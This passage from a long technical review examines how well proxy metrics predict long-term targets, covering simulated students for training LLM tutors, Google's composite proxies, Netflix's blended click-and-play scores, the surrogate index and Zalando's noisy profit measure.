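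Small Llama models trained on the real chats were much better at matching the students' style and the kinds of messages they sent, but reproduced only 5% to 8% of the mistakes. No method could predict every mistake, so the highest realistic rate is well below 100%, though nobody knows what it is.

These results do not apply directly to the ETH experiments, which let Llama make its own mistakes instead of asking it to act confused. Macina and colleagues argue that this gives the tutor a real problem to diagnose. That seems right, but a language model's mistakes may need different help from a child's. The simulated student also has no lasting memory, so its "learning" consists of having useful text in its context during the test. It therefore cannot show whether help that improves performance in practice has a lasting benefit, and the evidence from human students was most worrying on this point.

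In the simulation by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, LearnLM 2.0 almost never gave away the answer, but it raised the solve rate by only 4.3 percentage points, less than half the gain from the untrained Qwen model. In the British trial of LearnLM, its supervised messages clearly helped real pupils more than prewritten hints did. A low score with a simulated student therefore need not mean that a tutor is useless in a school. The comparison does not prove that the simulation ranked the tutors wrongly, because the two studies used different measures and possibly different versions of LearnLM.

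Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tested a policy in simulation and then in real use at Futurewhiz, a Dutch tutoring company. The policy chose one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for a language model, depending on the subject and topic. A language model then scored each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features of good teaching. With simulated students, the policy scored 0.694 and the company's usual instructions scored 0.647. In 656 conversations with 359 real high-school students, the policy scored 0.565 and the usual instructions 0.569.

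Simulation had favoured a strategy in which the student explains the topic to the tutor. After daily updates from real conversations, the policy switched to having an encouraging coach guide the student step by step. The trial was small, and it didn't test exactly the policy that won in simulation, because the researchers gave the live version only an eighth as much simulated training to keep it from adapting too closely to artificial students. Still, an apparently clear advantage disappeared with real students.

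### Better simulated students

One response is to build the student's knowledge into the simulation explicitly. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records which ideas a simulated student has mastered, separately from traits such as attention and perseverance, and generates each reply from both. This makes the student easier to control. The tutor trained with these students improved from 41 to 77 out of 100 on a score for not giving away answers, but a language model awarded those scores after conversations with simulated students.

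In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained simulators on the records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. They trained a model on many learners together, then adapted a copy to each individual. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when prompted to imitate the player. When given advice about a bad move, they switched to the recommended one 91% of the time, against 72% for GPT-5.4.

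The researchers then used the version trained on many players together to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a real player's bad move, and the simulated player chose again. The main part of the reward was the improvement in the move, as measured by a chess engine. Eight competitive chess players compared this tutor with two others with the same starting point, without knowing which was which.

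| Reward used in training | Explanations without a misleading error | Guidance, 1 to 5 | Personalisation, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the simulated player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a better simulator makes a better reward. With GPT-5.4 as the simulated player, reinforcement learning barely improved the guidance and lowered the personalisation rating. It also seemed to make the tutor less accurate, but the difference is only three of 74 ratings and could easily be chance.

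However, the StudentSim reward had two extra parts. One penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, and the other rewarded the intended teaching style. These correspond closely to accuracy and personalisation, the two ratings that improved most. The guidance rating is a fairer test of the simulator, where the advantage over GPT-5.4 was only 0.23 points. Yang and colleagues point out that both extra parts rely on the trained simulator's internal representations, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 does not expose. That is a practical advantage, but measuring how much the realistic responses contributed would require a version without the extra parts.

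The measure of how simulators respond to advice is also questionable because it counts a switch to the recommended move as success without checking what a real player would have done. A simulated player that always followed advice would get a perfect score, although real students often misunderstand it. The raters judged the explanations without testing whether anyone played better after reading them.

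Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* Ten measured learning in people, and only one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. Many of the others had different aims, so they should not all be counted as failures. The ten studies had mixed results, and the benefits depended on how the help was designed and whether students engaged with it. Adak and colleagues argue that the same trade-off between quick and delayed measures applies to choosing a reward, and that frequent rewards are easy to game. They also warn that a simulated student and an AI judge may share biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a tutor works.

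Testing a finished tutor takes far fewer real students than training one on them would. A trial comparing two tutors needs about 1,600 students per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations on an exam taken without help. A trial with 359 students in total, like the Dutch one, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. One trial would show which of two tutors was better, but not how well simulated gains predict real ones in general. Measuring that would take a series of trials like the 31 ASSISTments experiments, with the simulated effect of each change plotted against its effect on real students.

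## Google's recommendation experiments: building a proxy from past tests

To find out how well a proxy predicts the target, designers need many experiments that measured both. Tutoring companies rarely have enough, but Google has hundreds from one recommendation system, and its researchers have used them to build proxies for new tests.

Google needs these proxies to decide which changes to launch. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. A team builds a change meant to improve recommendations and tests it on a small share of users for one or two weeks. If the metrics look promising, the team takes the results to a launch review, where reviewers decide whether to release the change to everyone.

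The target is the number of people who use the product each day in the long run, which is hard to measure after two weeks. Most changes move it too little to detect, and the effect can change later as the novelty wears off and the users and the recommendation system learn. Sigerson and colleagues cite a case where Google's YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Reviewers who looked only at watch time after two weeks would probably have rejected the change.

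### Sensitive metrics track the target less closely

Zito and colleagues compared 70 short-term metrics across more than 300 past tests. For the long-term result, they used the average number of daily users over the last seven days of each 30-day test. Those days are late enough to avoid some novelty effects, but probably too early to show a reversal like the one at YouTube.

They calculated each metric's sensitivity, which is the share of tests in which its short-term effect was statistically significant. They also calculated the correlation, across tests, between the metric's estimated short-term effect and the estimated long-term effect on the target. More sensitive metrics tended to have lower correlations. The target's own short-term value had the lowest sensitivity and the highest correlation.

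Measures close to a change respond to it more readily than the target does. This part of the pattern is familiar from hints and exams.

Shared sampling noise probably exaggerates the pattern, though. Zito and colleagues used raw correlations, and they acknowledge the difficulty of separating correlated noise from correlated effects. Suppose the long-term estimate has a reliability of 0.2, and two metrics both have an effect correlation of 0.6 with the target. The precise metric has a reliability of 0.9 and a noise correlation of 0.3 with the target. The noisy metric has a reliability of 0.2 and a noise correlation of 0.8, as the target's own short-term value might. The raw correlations are then 0.34 for the precise metric and 0.76 for the noisy one. The noisy metric seems to track the target more than twice as closely, even though both metrics have the same effect correlation with it.

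### Proxies on the Pareto front

No single metric was both sensitive and closely correlated with the target, so Zito and colleagues combined several into a weighted average. Different weights give different trade-offs between sensitivity and correlation. For example, proxy A might be significant in 10% of tests and have a correlation of 0.6 with the target, while proxy B has 30% and 0.4, and proxy C has 20% and 0.35. B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to use C. A and B are on the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one measure means worsening the other.

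To find the front, the researchers divided sensitivity into 14 bands and searched each band for the weights with the highest correlation. Someone still has to choose one proxy from the front. Zito and colleagues leave this partly to judgement about the product, helped by a proxy score:

proxy score = (agreements − contradictions) / tests with a significant effect on the target.

A test is an agreement if the proxy and the target both move significantly in the same direction, and a contradiction if they both move significantly in opposite directions.

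The researchers then evaluated their chosen proxy on more than 500 tests from the following six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the target's short-term value. When the long-term effect on the target was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the short-term target. Neither measure was significant in the wrong direction in these tests. In other analyses, Zito and colleagues have seen the proxy contradict the target, but in fewer than 1% of experiments.

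However, the long-term target was significant in only a small share of the tests where the proxy was. Google did not publish the short-term target's sensitivity, but suppose it was significant in 2% of tests, which would put the proxy at 17%. The short-term target detected 41% of the significant long-term effects, so these can have occurred in at most about 5% of tests. The proxy detected 72% of them, which is at most 3.5% of tests. That leaves at least 13.5% of tests in which the proxy was significant and the long-term target was not. Such tests make up at least 79% of the proxy's significant results, whatever the short-term target's true sensitivity was.

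On average, the target moved in the same direction as the proxy in these unconfirmed cases. This is encouraging, but shared sampling noise could explain some of the agreement.

Most participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper thought that the short-run value of the target is often hard to beat as a proxy. The Google results conflict with this less than they seem to. The participants mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the same decisions as the long-run target, and at Google the short-term target was never significantly wrong, though it missed most of the effects.

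ShareChat, an Indian social media company, found a similar benefit without combining its metrics into one. In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues chose three metrics that had never significantly contradicted the company's target in past tests: daily active users, users with at least one positive engagement, and time spent. They counted a test as a success if any of the three improved significantly, with a stricter threshold because checking three metrics gives three chances of a false alarm. Compared with using daily active users alone, this reduced missed effects by 35%, or allowed the same accuracy with samples 3.5 times smaller.

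### Separating true effects from noise

Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights of a composite proxy to maximise its quality, which falls both when the proxy is noisy and when it is poorly aligned with the target. This determines how much correlation to give up for more sensitivity, which the Pareto front alone does not. Calculating proxy quality requires the variances and covariances of the true effects, which nobody can observe directly.

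They estimate these with a hierarchical model, in which each test's true effects on the proxies and the target are drawn from one joint normal distribution shared by all tests. The test's estimates are these true effects plus normally distributed noise. The researchers calculate each test's noise covariance from user-level data, then look for the covariance of true effects that best explains the estimates from all tests together. Large tests count for more because their estimates are less noisy, which is why Tripuraneni and colleagues preferred this method to splitting the users in each test.

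In their artificial example, the estimates for the proxy and the target each have a variance of 0.03, and their covariance is 0.016, so the raw correlation is 0.016/0.03, or about 0.53. Noise accounts for 0.02 of each variance and 0.014 of the covariance. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.01 for each and a covariance of 0.002, so the true correlation is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

### A portfolio of metrics

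For a composite proxy, quality is

covariance of its true effect with the target's true effect / (σ_Y × standard deviation of its estimated effect).

The weights do not affect σ_Y, the spread of true effects on the target, so the best weights maximise the rest of the ratio.

Investors face the same problem when they maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of risk. Each metric is like an asset whose return is the covariance between its true effects and the target's. The composite is the portfolio, and its risk is the standard deviation of its estimated effect. This risk includes both sampling noise and true movements in the metrics that are unrelated to the target.

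Combining metrics with independent noise cancels some of that noise, just as diversification reduces risk in finance. If two metrics nearly always move together, the second adds little, and the method will not give both a high weight. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the weights with a standard technique from portfolio theory. They hold the return fixed, minimise the variance without allowing negative weights, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

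Suppose a video site combines two metrics:

- Homepage watches are precise but only loosely related to the target (ρ = 0.3).
- Days active this week are noisy but better aligned (ρ = 0.6).

True effects have a variance of 1 on each metric and a correlation of 0.3 between the two metrics. In a test with one million users, the noise variance is 0.25 for homepage watches and 8 for active days. With 100 million users, both noise variances are a hundred times smaller. The noise in the two metrics is independent.

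With two metrics, the best weights are proportional to

watches: ρ of watches × variance of active days − ρ of active days × covariance

active days: ρ of active days × variance of watches − ρ of watches × covariance.

The variances here are those of the estimates, so they include noise. In the small test they are 1.25 for watches and 9 for active days, which gives

watches: 0.3 × 9 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 2.52

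active days: 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Watches therefore get 2.52/3.18, or 79%, of the weight. In the large test, the variances fall to 1.0025 and 1.08, and the same calculation gives watches only 22%.

| Users in the test | Weight on watches | Weight on active days | Quality, watches alone | Quality, active days alone | Quality, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
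| 100 million | 22% | 78% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The composite helps most in the small test, where neither metric is good enough alone. In the large test, it is hardly better than active days, but using the small test's weights would lower its quality from 0.59 to 0.41. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* shows that if a composite can include the target's own estimate, all the weight moves to that estimate as the test becomes infinitely large.

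Google's weights likewise shifted from less noisy metrics in small tests to better-aligned metrics in large ones. The researchers also found that noise variance was roughly the same constant divided by the number of users in every test. A team can therefore set the weights before a test begins, which also stops anyone from choosing weights to make the result look better.

### Results on 307 tests

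Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 tests of a recommendation system, most of which had between one million and 100 million users. Experts chose three metrics they believed reflected long-term satisfaction. The researchers divided the tests into four parts and evaluated each part using weights learned from the other three. The earlier method in the table, from a 2023 version of the paper by Zito and colleagues, chooses one fixed set of weights to maximise the proxy score. The last column shows the chance that a measure gives the right sign, calculated using the formula.

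| Proxy | Quality | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Sign right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New composite | 0.302 | 0.181 | 0.666 | 60% |
| Earlier composite | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.611 | 59% |
| Metric 1 | 0.174 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 56% |
| Metric 2 | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 58% |
| Metric 3 | 0.030 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 51% |

The new composite has the highest quality, at a modest 0.302. Its estimated effect accounts for about 9% of the variation in true effects on the target and has the wrong sign four times in ten. A team that used it to choose the best of ten changes would gain about 0.47 standard deviations on the target, compared with 1.54 if the team had perfect knowledge. The smaller gain is still a real benefit for a company that makes thousands of such decisions.

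Larger tests would probably not improve the composite's quality much. If effects were normal and all the tests were the same size, its sensitivity of 0.181 would imply a reliability of about 0.55. That puts its ρ at roughly 0.4, which is the most its quality could reach with those weights. The same rough calculation gives a ρ of about 0.5 for Metric 1 and 0.3 for Metric 2. So Metric 1 is better aligned with the target, but it is so noisy that Metric 2 has the higher quality.

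The improvement over the earlier composite is also small. Expected gains are proportional to quality, so they would rise by about 8%. The 0.055 difference in proxy score may come down to one or two tests. Metric 1 was significant in about 19 of the 307 tests, so it can have agreed with the target in at most about 19. A score of 0.611 is then possible only if the target was significant in no more than about 31 tests, and 0.055 of 31 is fewer than two tests.

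The quality figures use all the tests, but they depend on the same hierarchical model that chose the new composite's weights. The proxy score does not depend on that model and also favours the new composite, which is useful additional evidence. However, shared noise can raise the proxy score, because it compares each proxy with a noisy estimate of the target from the same users. The comparison also leaves out the long-term target itself, so it does not measure how much the company loses by not waiting for that target.

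### Do future changes resemble past ones?

The hierarchical model relies on the strong assumption that new changes resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the lack of significant evidence against it, their experience with the system, and the similar assumptions that other researchers make when they combine medical trials. Zito and colleagues add that most changes at Google are small adjustments to the recommendation algorithm, tested on similar numbers of people.

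That is a reasonable defence for routine adjustments, but a lack of significant evidence is weak reassurance because such problems can be hard to detect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) studied a related method that predicts slow outcomes from early ones. On data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the method was biased by about 25%, but a diagnostic test detected a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data.

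The evaluation on 307 tests does not check whether the assumption holds over time either, because the researchers mixed older and newer tests when they divided them into four parts. Zito and colleagues provide a stronger check because they built the proxy from earlier tests and tried it on later ones, although their six months of later tests cover only gradual change.

A bigger problem is using the proxy for a different kind of change from the one it was learned on. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a proxy learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and that it can go out of date even for notifications. The record of long tests also leaves out many extreme results, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. The record therefore has little information about how the proxy behaves at the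 extremes, where a team trying hard to raise the proxy is likely to end up.

### When teams design changes to move the proxy

A proxy can also change which ideas teams try. Schultzberg, a data scientist at the music service Spotify, calls this the proxy-metric trap. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg gives the example of the number of songs that people like. If a better recommendation algorithm raises this number, people have probably found more music they enjoy and may well stay longer. But a team can also raise it by making the like button bigger or adding an animation, which leaves the music the same. Schultzberg reports seeing teams raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term target barely moved, but gives no details of the experiments.

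This is causal Goodhart. Deliberately raising the number of likes would work if likes themselves made people stay, for instance because a full library gives them a reason to return. Even then, the benefit might stop after a few hundred songs, or reverse if their library fills with songs they don't really like.

Teams can still game a composite by pushing whichever component is easiest to move. In the video example, suppose a team makes homepage videos start automatically, and this raises homepage watches by three standard deviations of the usual true effects without changing active days or the target. In the small test, the composite would rise by 2.1 standard deviations of its usual estimates. The best of ten ordinary changes reaches only 1.54 on average, so the useless change would usually win. In the large test, it would raise the composite by only 0.7 standard deviations. The weights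 that are best for small tests therefore make the composite easier to game, because they put more emphasis on a metric that responds readily but has little to do with the target.

Besides using a proxy to choose among changes, Zito and colleagues added several metrics directly to Google's machine-learning systems. These metrics correlated with the target but were too narrow for the final proxy. The researchers report that this led to several launches that improved long-term user experience, but they give no figures. Adding the metrics to the systems also puts much more optimisation pressure on those metrics, and the correlations were measured before the systems optimised them.

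Zito and colleagues recommend checking proxies with a cumulative holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes launched based on the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined long-term effect of many launches, which is easier to detect than the effect of one. These comparisons helped Google catch launches that had slightly harmed the target. Spotify often uses a simpler version, keeping 10% of users on the old product for several weeks after a test to see whether a single change improved retention.

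Google also recalculates the proxy's weights every five to six months. If teams have been launching changes that raise one metric without helping the target, the new data should reduce that metric's weight. Until then, such changes will keep scoring well on the proxy.

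## Netflix: weighing clicks against plays

In the Google experiments, nobody could measure the long-term target before deciding what to launch. Netflix often can measure its target during a test, but most changes move it too little to detect. A change might produce a clear rise in clicks and a small, uncertain fall in plays, so someone has to decide which result to believe. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a Netflix paper, proposes using both and weighting them according to the size of the test.

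### One score from two measures

The blended score is a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

score = a × estimated effect on proxy + (1 − a) × estimated effect on target.

The company launches a change if its score is significantly above zero, and the best value of a is the one that gives the highest average gain on the target under this rule. No exact formula exists, but for reasonably large tests the best weights are approximately proportional to

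(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

- Σ is a table of the variances and covariance of true effects on the two measures, across experiments.
- Ω is the same kind of table for differences between individual people, so 2Ω/n is the sampling noise when the treatment and control groups have n people each.
- Γ lists the covariance of each measure's true effects with true effects on the target.
- z is the number of standard errors by which the score must exceed zero, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level.
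- The exponent −1 is a matrix inverse. As in regression, it gives each measure credit only for what it adds to the other.

Without the noise term, this would be a regression predicting a change's true effect on the target from its true effects on both measures. The target predicts itself perfectly, so it would get all the weight. The noise term is a penalty that moves weight away from noisy measures, and it shrinks as the test grows. If z is 0, the company launches every change with a positive score, and the formula gives the weights with the highest quality, as for Google's composites.

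A stricter threshold increases the penalty because, as in the earlier crossover example, a noisier measure needs a larger estimated effect to reach significance. In that example's simulation, ρ is 0.8 and the target is much noisier than the proxy. With the same settings and 1,000 people per group, the proxy gets 46% of the weight if the company launches every change with a positive score, 93% if it uses a 5% significance test, and 100% if it uses a 1% test.

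So a high weight on the proxy may partly reflect a strict launch rule. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, argue that such rules are often too strict. For one Netflix programme, they found that the threshold with the highest expected return was closer to 50% than to 5%, assuming launches cost nothing. The 5% threshold was best only if each launch cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers, or if the company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

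### What the blend gains

In the simulations, the blended score gave higher returns than either measure alone at every sample size. The table applies the paper's formulas to its settings, using tests at the 5% significance level. Each gain is the average per change tested, measured in standard deviations of the changes' true effects on the target.

| People per group | Weight on proxy | Gain, proxy alone | Gain, target alone | Gain, blend |
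|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.292 | 0.069 | 0.292 |
| 5,000 | 37% | 0.313 | 0.184 | 0.321 |
| 10,000 | 21% | 0.316 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 20,000 | 11% | 0.318 | 0.307 | 0.348 |

In small tests, the blend is practically the same as the proxy. It helps most when the two measures are about equally useful, and with 20,000 people per group it gains 9% more than the proxy and 13% more than the target.

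The weights apply to raw effects, so they depend on the units. In these settings, true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the target, so even with a weight of 11%, the proxy contributes slightly more than the target to the differences between scores.

In these simulations, the blend had to do at least as well as either measure alone, because the simulated company knew ρ exactly and could have put all the weight on one measure. A real company has to estimate ρ. If it believed ρ was 0.8 when it was really 0.4, then with 20,000 people per group the blend would gain 0.29, slightly less than the 0.31 from the target alone but more than the 0.16 from the proxy alone. So blending also gives some protection against overrating the proxy.

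### Why larger tests launch more useless changes

As mentioned earlier, a company that judges by the proxy alone becomes more likely to launch changes that do nothing for the target as its tests grow, unless ρ is 1. This is surprising, because people usually expect more data to make a decision safer. With ρ at 0.8, it happens as follows:

1. Consider only changes with no effect on the target. Most of them still affect the proxy, because the two measures are imperfectly correlated. Their true effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1 for all changes, and half of them are positive.
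2. With 1,000 people per group, the sampling noise in the proxy is 0.22, so an estimate must exceed 0.37 to be significant. Many of the positive effects are too small for that, and the company launches 28% of these useless changes.
3. With 20,000 people per group, the bar falls to 0.08. Nearly every change that truly raises the proxy now passes, and the company launches 45%.
4. As the test grows further, the rate approaches 50%, the share of these changes that raise the proxy at all.

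The significance test is working correctly, but its 5% error rate applies only to changes that have no effect on the proxy. If ρ is 1, a change that has no effect on the target has no effect on the proxy either, so the 5% rate also applies to changes that have no effect on the target.

Harmful changes also get through more often, but so do good ones:

| True effect on target | Launched with 1,000 per group | Launched with 20,000 per group |
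|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation worse | 3% | 7% |
| None | 28% | 45% |
| One standard deviation better | 75% | 88% |

The company still benefits on balance from the larger test, since its average gain rises from 0.292 to 0.318. The higher rate of useless launches matters most when each launch is expensive, for instance because engineers must maintain the new feature.

The blend reduces the problem but does not remove it. Its rate of useless launches is 28% with 1,000 people per group and still about 21% with 20,000. It falls to 5% only in extremely large tests, where nearly all the weight is on the target. A company that needs a strict limit on useless launches has to test the target itself.

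### Fifteen tests at Netflix

The paper then applies the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, meaning versions that Netflix compared with the existing product. The target is what the paper calls plays. Clicks come earlier and respond more easily, but are less closely tied to long-term engagement.

The spread of effects across arms was about 12 times the average standard error for clicks and twice the standard error for plays, so clicks were about six times as sensitive. About 60% of arms had a significant effect on clicks, and about 25% on plays.

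Effects on clicks and plays had a strong linear relationship. The paper checked for shared sampling noise by splitting each test in two and relating the click effects in one part to the play effects in the other. The line barely changed, which is plausible because these tests had between one million and 25 million people per arm.

The best score used only clicks when a test had fewer than about two million people per arm. At the median size of about five million, it put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. At 25 million, it put only about 10% on clicks. Netflix kept the scale of the effects confidential, so the 52% does not show how much clicks influenced the decisions. At every size in this range, the blend had the highest expected return and clicks alone did better than plays alone.

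This last result probably depends on the launch rule too. If the spread of play effects is twice their standard error, plays have a reliability of about 0.75 and a quality of 0.87. Under a rule that launches every positive estimate, clicks would be better only if ρ exceeded about 0.87. With a one-sided 5% test, the threshold would fall to about 0.63. These figures are for a typical test, and plays would be harder to beat in the largest ones.

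The returns are also model predictions based on weights and correlations estimated from the same 15 tests. The model assumes that effects are normally distributed, but with a spread of 12 standard errors, this would make about 87% of arms significant for clicks, not 60%. A few very large effects, or differences in test size, may account for much of the spread.

Chou and colleagues had earlier used measured results on the target to evaluate launch rules on a larger set of 123 past Netflix tests, which covered changes such as better recommendations. The old rule launched the arm with the largest significant gain on an existing proxy. The new rule added a proxy that combined several metrics. If either proxy was significant, it launched the arm with the largest gain on the combined proxy. They split each test's users as described earlier and estimated that Netflix would have gained about 33%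 more by following the new rule.

Netflix adopted the rule, although the p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09. That seems reasonable, since switching took little effort and the likely benefit was large. But the researchers had also tried other rules, so the winner's curse may have inflated the 33% figure somewhat.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

The better the proxy, the more it favours many small tests over a few large ones. In the simulation settings, suppose the company wants an 80% chance of launching a change that improves the target by one standard deviation. It needs about 19,800 people per group if it judges by the target, but only about 1,800 if it uses a proxy with a ρ of 0.8, so it can test eleven times as many ideas with the same number of people. If ρ is 0.6, the company can't reach 80% using the proxy alone, however large the test, because too many changes that improve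 the target fail to raise the proxy.

Once tests are large enough to meet the chosen standard, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* recommends putting additional people into new tests rather than existing ones. Enlarging a test has diminishing returns, while a new test offers another chance to find a good idea. The proof covers thresholds up to z = 2.414, a one-sided significance level of about 0.8%. Under a stricter threshold, a small test may almost never lead to a launch, and doubling its size could more than double its return.

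Without the requirement of an 80% chance, the best test size in the model would keep shrinking. Sudijono and colleagues find a natural limit by assuming that the average idea is slightly harmful. A very small test then provides too little evidence to justify a launch, so there is a best size even if testing is free. For a Netflix programme with 250 million people available, that size was far below the several million people currently used per test, and the best number of tests was several orders of magnitude higher than the number actually run.

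No company has that many untested ideas, and each test also takes staff time. When Sudijono and colleagues included fixed costs per test, the best number of tests fell but was still several times the current number. Their calculation assumes that extra ideas would be as good as existing ones, which seems optimistic if a company has already tried its most promising ideas.

### Predicting an outcome that nobody has seen yet

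A blended score needs at least a noisy estimate of the target. If the target can't be measured for months or years, a company can predict it from early outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Researchers take a group of people whose early and long-term outcomes are both known, and fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early ones. They then apply the model to a second group, the participants in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treatment and control.

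Google's composite and the Netflix blend are fitted to effects across many experiments, whereas the surrogate index is fitted to differences between people. Those differences can be misleading, as the news site's heavy readers showed, so the index needs the strong assumption, called surrogacy, that the treatment acts on the target only through the proxies. More precisely, among people with the same proxy values and background, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the target.

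Athey and colleagues describe an index that predicts purchases from clicks on adverts. If the index is fitted to data from informative adverts, it will overestimate purchases from a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error. For the same reason, several different tests should predict later earnings better than one test that a school can teach to.

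Hidden traits can violate surrogacy even if the treatment affects the target only through the proxy. Suppose free time raises both clicks and retention, and a new design raises retention only by raising clicks. Among people with equally many clicks, those with the new design have less free time on average, because the design produced some of their clicks, so they stay less often than those with the old design. A model that omits free time overestimates the effect of clicks on retention, and therefore the design's benefit.

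The method also assumes comparability, meaning that the proxies predict the target in the same way in both groups.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In a randomised trial in Riverside County, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They trained an index on three other locations and applied it to Riverside's early results. From the first quarter's results, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points. With three quarters it predicted 4.2 points, and with six quarters 6.1, with a standard error about 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The average effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstated the nine-year effect because the benefit faded.

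The match is impressive, but the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. Their test also rejected comparability at six quarters. Without assuming surrogacy, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The researchers suggest building a public library of indices that have correctly predicted long-term effects, so that others can reuse them for similar programmes.

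Small violations of the assumption that a treatment acts only through the proxy can be damaging and hard to notice. Chen simulated experiments with 10,000 people in which a fifth of the long-term outcomes were already known. When between 9% and 37% of the treatment's effect bypassed the proxy, the index's confidence intervals were unreliable, but a diagnostic test missed the problem in most datasets. With 100,000 people, this happened between 3% and 16%. A larger experiment can detect smaller violations, but its confidence intervals are narrower, so smaller violations also make them unreliable.

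Sigerson and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty for online platforms. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the company has measured the proxies, so surrogacy fails by definition. Many workshop participants doubted that surrogacy held on their own platforms, but they thought a biased index could still lead to good launch decisions, which requires less than an accurate estimate does.

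### How often the index agreed with a longer test

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 arms in total. They predicted each person's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of that outcome, then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days.

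The index and the 63-day result agreed in about 95% of cases. When the index supported a launch, the 63-day result also supported it 79% of the time. The index supported 65% of the launches that the 63-day results supported, and it never supported a change that had a significantly negative effect after 63 days.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, and always concluding "no clear effect" would have matched those 79%. It is also slightly inconsistent with the other figures. About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, so the two methods could agree at most 92.5% of the time. The 79% and 65% figures for launches are more informative.

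The comparison also favours the index because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both estimates come from the same people, so they share sampling noise. But the 63-day result is noisy too, so some of the launches that the index missed may not have been worth making.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the launches it missed. Replacing two-month tests with two-week ones could allow up to four times as many, so they conclude that the faster cycle is probably better. This assumes that extra tests require few resources and that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to test.

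## Zalando: judging a proxy when the target is mostly noise

Netflix could compare clicks with plays because plays were fairly reliable in tests with millions of people. Many companies have a much noisier target, so they use a proxy, but they need measurements of that same noisy target to check whether the proxy is a good one. Provenzano, who works at the online fashion retailer Zalando, studied this problem using 262 past experiments from one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers per group.

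The target was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. The 69 candidate proxies were 14 individual metrics and 55 combinations of them. The median candidate had a reliability of 0.759, but profit had a reliability of only 0.104, the lowest of all. So about 90% of the variation in measured profit effects was noise, despite the millions of customers. Even the 0.104 is uncertain. Its interval runs from −0.27 to 0.32, so the data are compatible with no true variation in profit effects. The estimate can be negative, although true reliability cannot, because the calculation subtracts the expected noise from the observed variation.

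Measured profit has a reliability of 0.104, so judging a change by it gives the right sign about 60% of the time. A proxy with the median reliability would be a better guide if its effect correlation with profit exceeded about 0.37. But the company has to use the same noisy profit data to find out which of the 69 candidates have a high effect correlation.

### The case for subtracting shared noise

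Companies usually rank proxies by the raw correlation between estimated effects on the proxy and on the target. This correlation includes sampling noise shared by the two estimates. Analysts at Meta have warned that even if both groups in every experiment saw the same website, the correlation would equal the person-level correlation between the proxy and the target.

In 2022, Cunningham and Kim proposed measuring the shared noise with experiments of this kind and subtracting it. Bibaut and colleagues developed a version for Netflix that estimates the noise from individual users' data. In tests on Netflix experiments cut down to smaller samples, it reduced the median bias in the covariance between a short-term and a long-term metric by about 63%. They measured bias against the corrected covariance from the full-size experiments, so the benchmark itself depended on the method, though the correction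 matters less at full size.

Subtraction protects a company from proxies that look good because they share noise with the target, such as clicks on clickbait or the poor proxy that outscored a good one in the simulation by Chou and colleagues.

### How an exact correction can spoil a ranking

Provenzano accepts that subtraction removes a real bias, but points out that a company choosing a proxy only needs to put the candidates in the right order. A more accurate estimate for each candidate does not guarantee a more accurate order. Provenzano gives an example with two proxies, where A is truly better than B:

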